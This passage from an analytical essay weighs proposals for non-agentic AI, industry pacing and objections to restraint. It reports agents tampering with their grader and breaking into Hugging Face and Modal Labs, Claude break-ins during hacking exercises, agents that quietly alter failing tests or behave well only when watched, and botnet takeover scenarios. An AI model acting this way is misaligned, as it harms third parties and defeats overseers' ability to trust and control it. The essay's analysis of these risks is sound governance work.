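If an experiment takes three weeks and the scientists spend a day reviewing the AI's advice, removing their review would shorten each round by less than 5%. Human review slows software repair much more. If a machine needs two minutes to write and test a repair and a person needs ten minutes to read and apply it, an agent working alone gets through attempts six times as fast. This is the delay we would expect from Gwern's argument, and the comparison suggests that non-agentic AI would compete best where the slow part of the work is physical.

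But laboratories may not stay slow. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems that form hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. As such laboratories get faster, the day of human review becomes a larger share of the total time.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection. It argues that correlations alone cannot reveal causes, so a system that never acts cannot learn how the world works and will always trail systems that can explore. In the drug example, though, the scientists' experiments supply the missing interventions, and the training data would include the results of many earlier experiments. A commenter on the post says that simple assumptions also help, such as that causes usually come before effects. The author replies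 that this won't solve much, and that without acting, the system would only index what people already know. That seems too strong, since the system can choose an informative experiment that nobody has run. But it has to wait for someone to run that experiment, so the point about falling behind is harder to answer.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

Scientist AI's most obvious weakness is that it could easily be turned into an agent. A programmer could write a loop that queries the system for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The query supplies the goal, the growing record the memory, and the tools connected to the loop the affordances. Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion themselves and note that the incoming observations could give the system situational awareness. The 2026 paper likewise says that its guarantees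 don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

A loop is not always necessary for a tool to lead to an agent. The LessWrong post repeats the older worry that a tool asked for a plan (here, to cure cancer) may recommend building an agent.

LawZero's reply is partly technical. The guard could refuse an answer if releasing it looked too risky, and Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and bar the public from asking what an expert would do in the user's position. These measures only restrain users who have to go through LawZero's software, so they wouldn't stop a company that had its own copy of the Predictor or someone who stole one. Bengio and colleagues accept that dealing with misuse will also take laws and treaties. They hope countries will agree on such rules more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits more safely.

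An agent built this way would still have an advantage over today's agents, because its goal would be written in the loop, where an auditor could read it, and every action could pass through the guard. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, any goals are somewhere in the network's billions of numbers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) reports that the organization is already researching agentic extensions, which suggests that it expects demand for such agents. Scientist AI may therefore turn out to be as much a proposal for safer agents as an alternative to agents.

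### Dividing the work among services

Drexler's plan to divide work among separate services needs no new kind of training. *Reframing Superintelligence* calls this plan Comprehensive AI Services. Each service has limited time and resources, delivers a result and stops. The laboratory might use one service to search the literature, another to predict toxicity and a third to plan how to make the compound, so no single service would be responsible for finding a drug.

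Such an economy could be as capable as a general agent because some of the services would develop new services. If the laboratory needed a tool for reading lung scans, one service could propose designs, another could train them and a third could test the results. AI would speed up AI research, but no single system would rewrite itself, and people could inspect what passed between the stages. Drexler still allows a service to act as an agent for its user, provided that its task has limits.

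This is the easiest of the proposals to start on, but it gives the least protection against by-products of training. A company today would probably run all three of the laboratory's services on one general model with different instructions. The boundaries would then exist in the surrounding software, and the model could still plan, recognise tests and hack as well as before. To get the full benefit, developers would have to train separate, narrower models, which costs more. Removing particular capabilities from a general model might eventually be cheaper, but this is still experimental.

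### Limits on autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face would draw the line at the amount of control people hand over. Their 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sorts systems built on language models into five levels:

- the model's output has no effect on what the program does next;
- the model chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out;
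- the model chooses which tools to run and what to give them;
- the model decides whether to continue and what step to take next;
- the model writes and runs new code of its own.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with each level of autonomy, because a system that can do more without permission can also do more damage before anyone notices. Errors early in a long task carry through to later steps, and access to more accounts and files puts more private information at risk. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by checking other systems. They see more promise in systems that leave people some control, and don't object to all agents.

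Their argument covers ordinary harms as well as takeover, so it doesn't depend on whether models develop goals. But they draw the line in a difficult place, reserving "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run code beyond limits set in advance. The coding agents that companies now sell routinely write and run code, usually within some limits, so how well those limits hold matters more than the agent's level of autonomy. Claude's break-ins during its hacking exercises happened because a limit that people thought was in place was missing.

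Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, argues in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in its field but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general and intelligent but leaves the actions to people. Aguirre would let developers keep building systems like these, with stricter rules for those strong in two of the properties, but would not let them combine all three until someone could show how to control the result.

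Aguirre's proposal gives developers more freedom than Scientist AI does, since they may choose which property to leave weak. A company could sell a highly capable agent for running a warehouse, or a highly intelligent general adviser, but not a general agent that does a programmer's or researcher's whole job, which is what the leading companies are competing to build. All three properties also come in degrees. A chatbot gains autonomy every time its developer adds a tool or lets it work for longer, so a rule would need a threshold and a way to test whether a system exceeds it.

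### Suleyman and Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, whose company sells agents, warned against building AI that seems conscious in the August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He worried that people would come to believe such a system had feelings, whether or not it did, and campaign for its rights. The features that would create this impression include a long memory, claims to have experiences, a consistent sense of self, and the ability to set goals and act on them. Suleyman thought developers could build these features by combining existing techniques, and so could also choose not to.

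The appearance of feelings overlaps only partly with situational awareness. A company could follow all of Suleyman's advice about appearances and still train a model that knows it is a language model undergoing a test, because such a model need not claim to feel anything. A companion app can also talk movingly about its feelings with almost no information about how its developer trained it.

In November 2025, Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* called for very capable systems aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, and rejected the idea of an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. Microsoft formed a team to pursue this approach.

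Microsoft's products are less restrained. Its Copilot Studio lets businesses build agents that start work on their own when, for example, an email arrives. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells a coding agent that takes a reported bug, works on it in the background and submits a fix. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, which companies use to track their agents. These products fit Suleyman's position only if the limits on each agent actually constrain it, and customers set many of those limits.

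A person still normally reviews the GitHub agent's repair before it becomes part of the product. The agent can make many attempts without waiting, then ask for approval once at the end. This removes most of the delay in the software example, so it is a more realistic compromise for a company under competitive pressure than approving every action. However, the reviewer sees the finished repair and may know little about what the agent did to produce it.

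## The case for leading carefully and slowing down together

Bengio, Drexler and Aguirre want to change what developers build. Anthropic's leaders intend to keep building general agents, but they want the industry to build them more carefully and, since the summer of 2026, more slowly. They make two arguments that are somewhat at odds. One is that a cautious company should stay at the frontier because its rivals will copy its safety practices. The other is that the industry needs to slow down, but a company slowing down alone would achieve little.

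### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its strategy a race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from the belief that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Several companies can build powerful AI, so a company that refused would leave those decisions to the others. By taking part, it could make its own models safer and, Amodei argues, influence other companies' models.

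Some of that influence comes from publishing. Rivals can adopt safety techniques they read about, and detailed analyses of the risks can help outsiders oversee the industry. Amodei's most concrete example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to negotiate anything.

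This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and rivals may have had other reasons for adopting the same practices. He admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over others, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. When Anthropic releases a better coding agent, its competitors have to match both the agent and any safety practice that came with it. Amodei says Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension but that its record supports the strategy overall.

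Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's influence on its rivals' safety practices justifies the acceleration it causes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. He considers Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", though spreading them might justify some acceleration if they were good enough to make superintelligence safe. He also notes Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. A company in second place might therefore keep much of its influence while causing less acceleration. The argument for staying in front depends on how much influence the company would lose, which nobody has measured.

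Mowshowitz's smaller worry about the hiring story is that applicants may pretend to care about X to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what researchers want. He thinks the results are usually good anyway.

We expect leading by example to spread safeguards for powerful models much more readily than a refusal to build them. Suppose a new safety test costs a company 1% of its research budget and helps it hire several excellent people. Rivals have good reason to copy it. Refusing to train models on day-long tasks might also attract some recruits, but it would drive away customers and other researchers, and the company could lose the lead that made its example influential. A company that follows this strategy therefore has a particular reason to keep building agents.

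### Why a lone pause would change little

The argument for slowing down together appeared in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute. They thought recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for, since Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software. They warned that the occasional misalignment in today's models could then compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

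Favaro and Clark thought that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. But a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. They wrote that one company could pause immediately, but this would mostly change who was in front and wouldn't produce the wider public deliberation they thought was missing.

A useful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark found this harder than arms control in some ways, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. They expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if verification were possible and other developers at or near the frontier did the same.

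People disagreed at once about what Anthropic had asked for. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic was the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Members of the campaign group ControlAI published a post titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause". Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic wanted the mechanism to exist but didn't ask anyone to use it yet. Amadori, of ControlAI, also objected to a policy essay that Amodei published soon afterwards, arguing that survival requires global restrictions on developing powerful AI, not just on deploying it.

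### Two versions of the dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Favaro and Clark's conditional offer suggests a more hopeful possibility. The table gives made-up payoffs, combining profit and safety, for developer A competing with developer B.

| What the developers do | Value to A in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to A if A wants to slow down whenever B does |
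|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 |

With the values in the middle column, A should race whatever it expects B to do, but the right-hand column is what game theorists call an assurance game, in which A should race only if it thinks B will probably race. If p is the probability that B slows down, slowing down is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should therefore slow down if p is more than one half.

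Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did, which fits the assurance game. If every leading developer felt the same way, reliable information about one another might be enough for them all to slow down. But Favaro and Clark also warned that the incentive to defect quietly would be "enormous", which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, verification would help only if a developer caught cheating lost what it hoped to gain, for example because its rivals immediately resumed training. In both games, A gains nothing by slowing down while B races.

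### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies made a similar argument in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. An early version had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. By September, the letter had 1,386.

The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan,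 2026) described this as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary.

So many people could sign the letter partly because it committed them to little. It set no limit on training and named no capability that companies should leave out. In their personal comments, the signatories disagreed about what should happen next. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever wrote that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that no actor was willing to stop alone.

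Gao's remark is good evidence of what people inside these companies believe about competition. It's weaker evidence that the belief is true, because employees of a company that keeps racing have an obvious reason to think it has no choice.

### What changed Amodei's mind

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow improvements to their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents tampered with their grading system and broke into Hugging Face.

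OpenAI had disclosed the incident on July 21. The agents, which were trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test, had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

Amodei thought this made the incident too easy to dismiss. The agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He feared that in six to twelve months, a group of agents just as misaligned but more capable might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that alignment and security won't improve much in the meantime. But the agents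 in the incident had already combined long-range action, knowledge of their grader and hacking skill, outside any limits their developer had intended. Amodei added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He said he had rejected earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, so he thought researchers would have had little to study. Current models, by contrast, he said, offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

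On this view, developers need to build somewhat dangerous agents to learn how to make agents safe, and the best time to slow down is after models start to fail in instructive ways but before the failures become catastrophic. This view agrees with the earlier argument for a long period of visible, minor failures, and it counts against declining to build agents from the start. The difficulty is that a developer has to recognise this period while it lasts, and Amodei thought in September that as little as six months of it might remain.

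### Three steps, and a limit set by China

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Rivals that jointly hold back a product can break competition law, so Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.
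3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Without the third step, Amodei would have democratic countries slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese developers allows. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if democratic countries slowed down more than that. Each delay uses up part of the lead. If American companies were eight months ahead, they could delay four times by two months each, and then not again until they had rebuilt the lead. Eight months would also be less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Export controls on advanced chips, which he also supports, might lengthen the lead, but otherwise the extra time would have to come from an agreement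 with China.

### The other companies respond

The leaders of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, Saturday, September 12. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Hassabis also pointed to Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body in his post, which *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces in full.

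Altman's promise came two and a half hours after Amodei's, which looks like an example of the race to the top. But *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman also said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, so OpenAI may already have been moving in that direction. Access for evaluators should also spread easily, because a company can grant it without making its models less capable.

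OpenAI had said in its July statement on the employees' letter that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on tools to make this possible (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Pachocki wanted to act sooner. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until shared safety standards were in place, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

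Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that by mid-September, Altman was saying OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. He expected the shift towards safety to have downsides but to be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Slowing down did not mean stopping, however. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) notes that on November 30, Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people and, on the same day, described continuing to build smarter AI as "imperative". These statements are compatible if the limits are well above today's models, but such limits would restrict little for now.

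### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei means what he writes, but objects to Amodei being the one to decide. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly by requiring rivals to adopt tests and audits that it already carries out. He expects the company to revise these proposals whenever they get in its way. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

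Karpf is most persuasive about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of what its staff earn will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. His concern about independence is reasonable, since the terms of METR's recent review allowed Anthropic to veto publication.

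Karpf goes too far in his broader charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's September essay called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November he outlined legislation. But a company can support binding rules and still try to shape them to suit itself. Karpf would rather have existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the law more aggressively.

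### Whether they mean it

Others doubt the executives' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. Berkowitz suggested that the industry might only avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms by publicly putting safety first. Mok thought the executives' messages almost looked coordinated and pointed to the competitive, financial and political interests involved, though he didn't dismiss the concern about safety. China's response matters for Amodei's third step, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

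These critics confuse whether the executives are afraid with whether they will give anything up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay, said the fear was real and "not a marketing stunt". He still accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the fear. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. People who hold such beliefs may keep racing if they think someone worse would take their place. Sacks's dare is therefore a better test than any judgment about sincerity, because it would show what the companies will give up.

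### What a developer would forgo

A developer that followed Anthropic's position as it stood in December 2026 would accept these costs now, whatever its rivals did:

- Some privacy, because outside evaluators would see its training process and could report incidents.
- Some time before starting to train a new model. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.
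- Two weeks of research use. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

The developer would slow down much further, or pause for a time, only if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It would also support speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is the closest this position comes to ruling out a particular capability.

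This approach would still allow agents, day-long tasks, coding, hacking skill and situational awareness. Developers could also keep using AI for AI research, as long as people kept directing the work. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting model training or technical progress, and he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

The 14-day wait is a small sacrifice. If a new frontier model arrived every four months, the wait would take up about 12% of that time, and researchers could keep using the previous model throughout. Six weeks is a larger sacrifice, which Amodei calls "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The six-week delay is training restraint, but it postpones every capability equally, and the model may gain all of them once training begins. A company three months ahead could wait six weeks and still lead. If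 it gave up coding agents permanently, its rivals' agents would keep improving, and a lead of a few months would not make up for that.

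## The case against holding back at all

Amodei wants to slow AI down somewhat, and many of his critics want to slow it down much more. Other people think deliberate delay is unnecessary or harmful. Few of them discuss a developer that gives up agents altogether, but most of their objections would apply to that developer too.

### Delayed cures and the race with China

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If agents would bring those cures sooner, refusing to build agents would let people die who could have been saved.

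This argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths and that restraint postpones the whole benefit by a year. The delay then leads to 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, it still saves more lives than are lost, on average, if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points. A well-used year could easily seem worth it to someone who puts that chance at 10%, as Hubinger roughly does, but not to someone who puts it near zero.

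The calculation probably overstates how much would be lost if only one company gave up agents. Its rivals would keep building them and would still produce many of the cures, though this also means the company would reduce the danger less. Tools such as AlphaFold would also keep helping biologists.

The other fear is losing the lead to China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, names David Sacks among those who oppose safety regulation on these grounds. Sacks was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and co-chairs the president's science and technology council. His stated objections to Amodei's plans mostly concern who would pay for them. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that he repeated his charge of regulatory capture against the November proposals, because large laboratories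 can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models can't. For example, a $25 million testing programme would add 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run but would bankrupt a start-up that adapts existing models for hospitals. Lawmakers could exempt small models, although safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

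Sacks also opposed an antitrust waiver, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel", as Constantin reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). But his dare to the companies to slow down on their own is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because China would gain as much from a voluntary slowdown as from one required by law.

The Astral Codex Ten post answers the China argument by estimating that America had about ten times China's computing power, worth a lead of one to two years, and that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. Later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%. America could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times. Chip exports affect that lead far more. The post cites projections that America would add 31 times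 as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if the government allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China. Sacks had worked to loosen the controls on those exports.

These figures are good evidence against the claim that testing and disclosure would lose the race. They don't show that America could give up agents and still win, since that would set it back by far more than 2%. The post's author also expects China to accept slightly weaker models and try to win on applications, such as running factories and piloting drones. Many of those applications need agents, so American developers that refused to build them would be holding back where China most wants to compete. How serious this is depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are.

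The case against holding back also depends on what a lead in AI would achieve. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

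Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as America could without losing. This concedes much of the China argument, but only after testing whether China would agree to slow down.

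### Whether the danger is real

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, thinks the danger that a delay is meant to reduce does not exist. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding a company called AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he considers the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents "totally preventable". LeCun said the agents did what their developers had asked and escaped because the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed.

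LeCun also rejected pacing AI development at an event in Seoul on October 12, as the journalist 박 reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He argued that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces what people already know, and that it doesn't understand the physical world well enough to threaten human control. He expects gradual progress in one field after another, so he rules out the sudden arrival of an AI that could dominate humanity.

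LeCun's exceptions are too large for his conclusion. Hacking and automated AI research are mostly software and mathematics, and they are the capabilities that most worry people concerned about AI takeover. An AI system can break into a company's servers without understanding how to load a dishwasher. VandeHei and Allen report that on November 30, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group.

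LeCun wants new AI systems that understand their surroundings and predict what to do next. These would be better at agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense. So even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, his argument offers little reassurance about the systems he wants to build.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to adopt AI slowly and thought people could keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

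Kapoor and Narayanan had changed part of this view by September 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they no longer treat the problem as solved, because more capable agents will need better security measures that limit what an agent can do even if its goals are bad.

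That first admission weakens the argument from slow adoption. *AI as Normal Technology* may be right that hospitals and banks will take decades to reorganise around AI, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more generally that a technology can affect society gradually and still differ from earlier technologies and be harder to control.

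Their disagreement with Amodei about automated research is narrower than it looks. In a September note, Narayanan points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster, with unclear benefits to users. He expects the same in research, with people still doing the work that nobody can specify as a task.

METR's November estimate for Anthropic suggests a larger effect. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio is sceptical because Anthropic commissioned the report, withheld the most useful evidence from publication and was about to sell shares. METR also called the estimate substantially uncertain, and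 benchmark scores are not the outcomes Narayanan has in mind. Still, a doubling would matter to anyone counting on slow progress.

Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics of superintelligence, supports some restraint. He thinks the human bottleneck keeps people in control and that full recursive self-improvement could remove it, so he considers that closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. This approach would restrict one use of agents but leave developers free to build most of them.

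### What customers can and can't punish

Sacks thinks market pressure and product liability already discipline AI companies. This is partly right, because a business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files or ignores its instructions. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, with Kapoor and Narayanan among its coauthors, that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. If buyers had such measurements, companies would have more reason to compete on reliability.

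But a customer can only punish failures that it sees. Suppose agent A fails at 5% of its jobs and agent B at 1%. A customer that runs 1,000 jobs a month will see about 50 failures from A and 10 from B, and will soon switch to B. Now suppose B also sends a customer's passwords to an outside server in one job out of a million. After ten months, there is only about a 1% chance that this has happened to the customer, who might not notice if it did. If all customers together run a billion jobs a year, B will leak passwords about 1,000 times. Customers will have chosen B for its lower rate of ordinary errors while learning almost nothing about the leaks.

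Hidden misbehaviour can even improve sales. An agent that quietly alters a failing test appears to finish more jobs than one that admits it is stuck, so a customer who counts finished jobs would choose the first agent. A model that behaves well only while someone is checking creates the same problem, because its buyer has the same experience as the buyer of an honest model.

Customers also have little reason to punish harm to other people. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face while taking a test, so no customer had received a faulty product. Much of the pressure on OpenAI has come from governments instead. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They want investigators to focus on management's decisions, and worry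 that calling the agents "rogue" will help the company's defence. Karpf goes further and calls the current race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

Liability can make companies pay for some of the harm that customers ignore. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was negligent. Kapoor and Narayanan also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But product liability rules fit poorly when the agent was never for sale, and the threat of damages works best for harms a court can trace and a company can afford. No company could pay for an AI takeover, so liability gives the weakest protection against the danger that training restraint is meant to prevent.

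### Building agents while they are weak

Someone who takes the danger seriously might still want developers to build agents early. One reason is Amodei's point that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much. He writes that aligning them was like trying to "study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria".

Refusing to build agents then might also have made the first agents more dangerous. Suppose AI's planning ability rises one level a year, and an agent that plans at level 4 could do serious damage. If developers build agents from the start, they see agents fail at levels 1, 2 and 3 first. If they build only tools for four years, the tools still reach level 4. Then somebody writes the short program that turns a tool into an agent, and the first agent people have to control is already dangerous. Some people have concluded from this that developers should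 speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, the reverse of what Bengio proposes.

Events in 2026 support part of this argument. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the public learned of misbehaving agents while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. However, the known incidents exclude any that agents managed to hide. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for seven months even though the model wasn't trying to conceal it.

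For a developer deciding what to do now, the argument is much weaker than it was in 2023. Weak agents exist, and researchers can study them without training stronger ones. Amodei draws roughly this conclusion when he calls for slower progress. Developers could still use the bacteria comparison to justify continuing, because anyone can say that current agents are too simple to provide evidence about later ones. But the same reasoning would justify building every new model until one was too dangerous to study. A developer that makes this argument should say in advance what it hopes to learn from the next model that it can't learn from the current one.

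The worry that tools could suddenly become agents is a stronger objection to some kinds of restraint than to others. If a company trains an excellent planner and only declines to connect it to the internet, most of the danger remains. Declining to train long-range planning leaves much less for someone else to convert into an agent, but it also gives up more of the tool's usefulness.

Early agents give researchers something to study, but if METR's estimate is right, they also help developers build their successors faster, which leaves researchers less time to learn from each generation before the next arrives.

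## Can the dangerous capabilities be separated from the useful ones?

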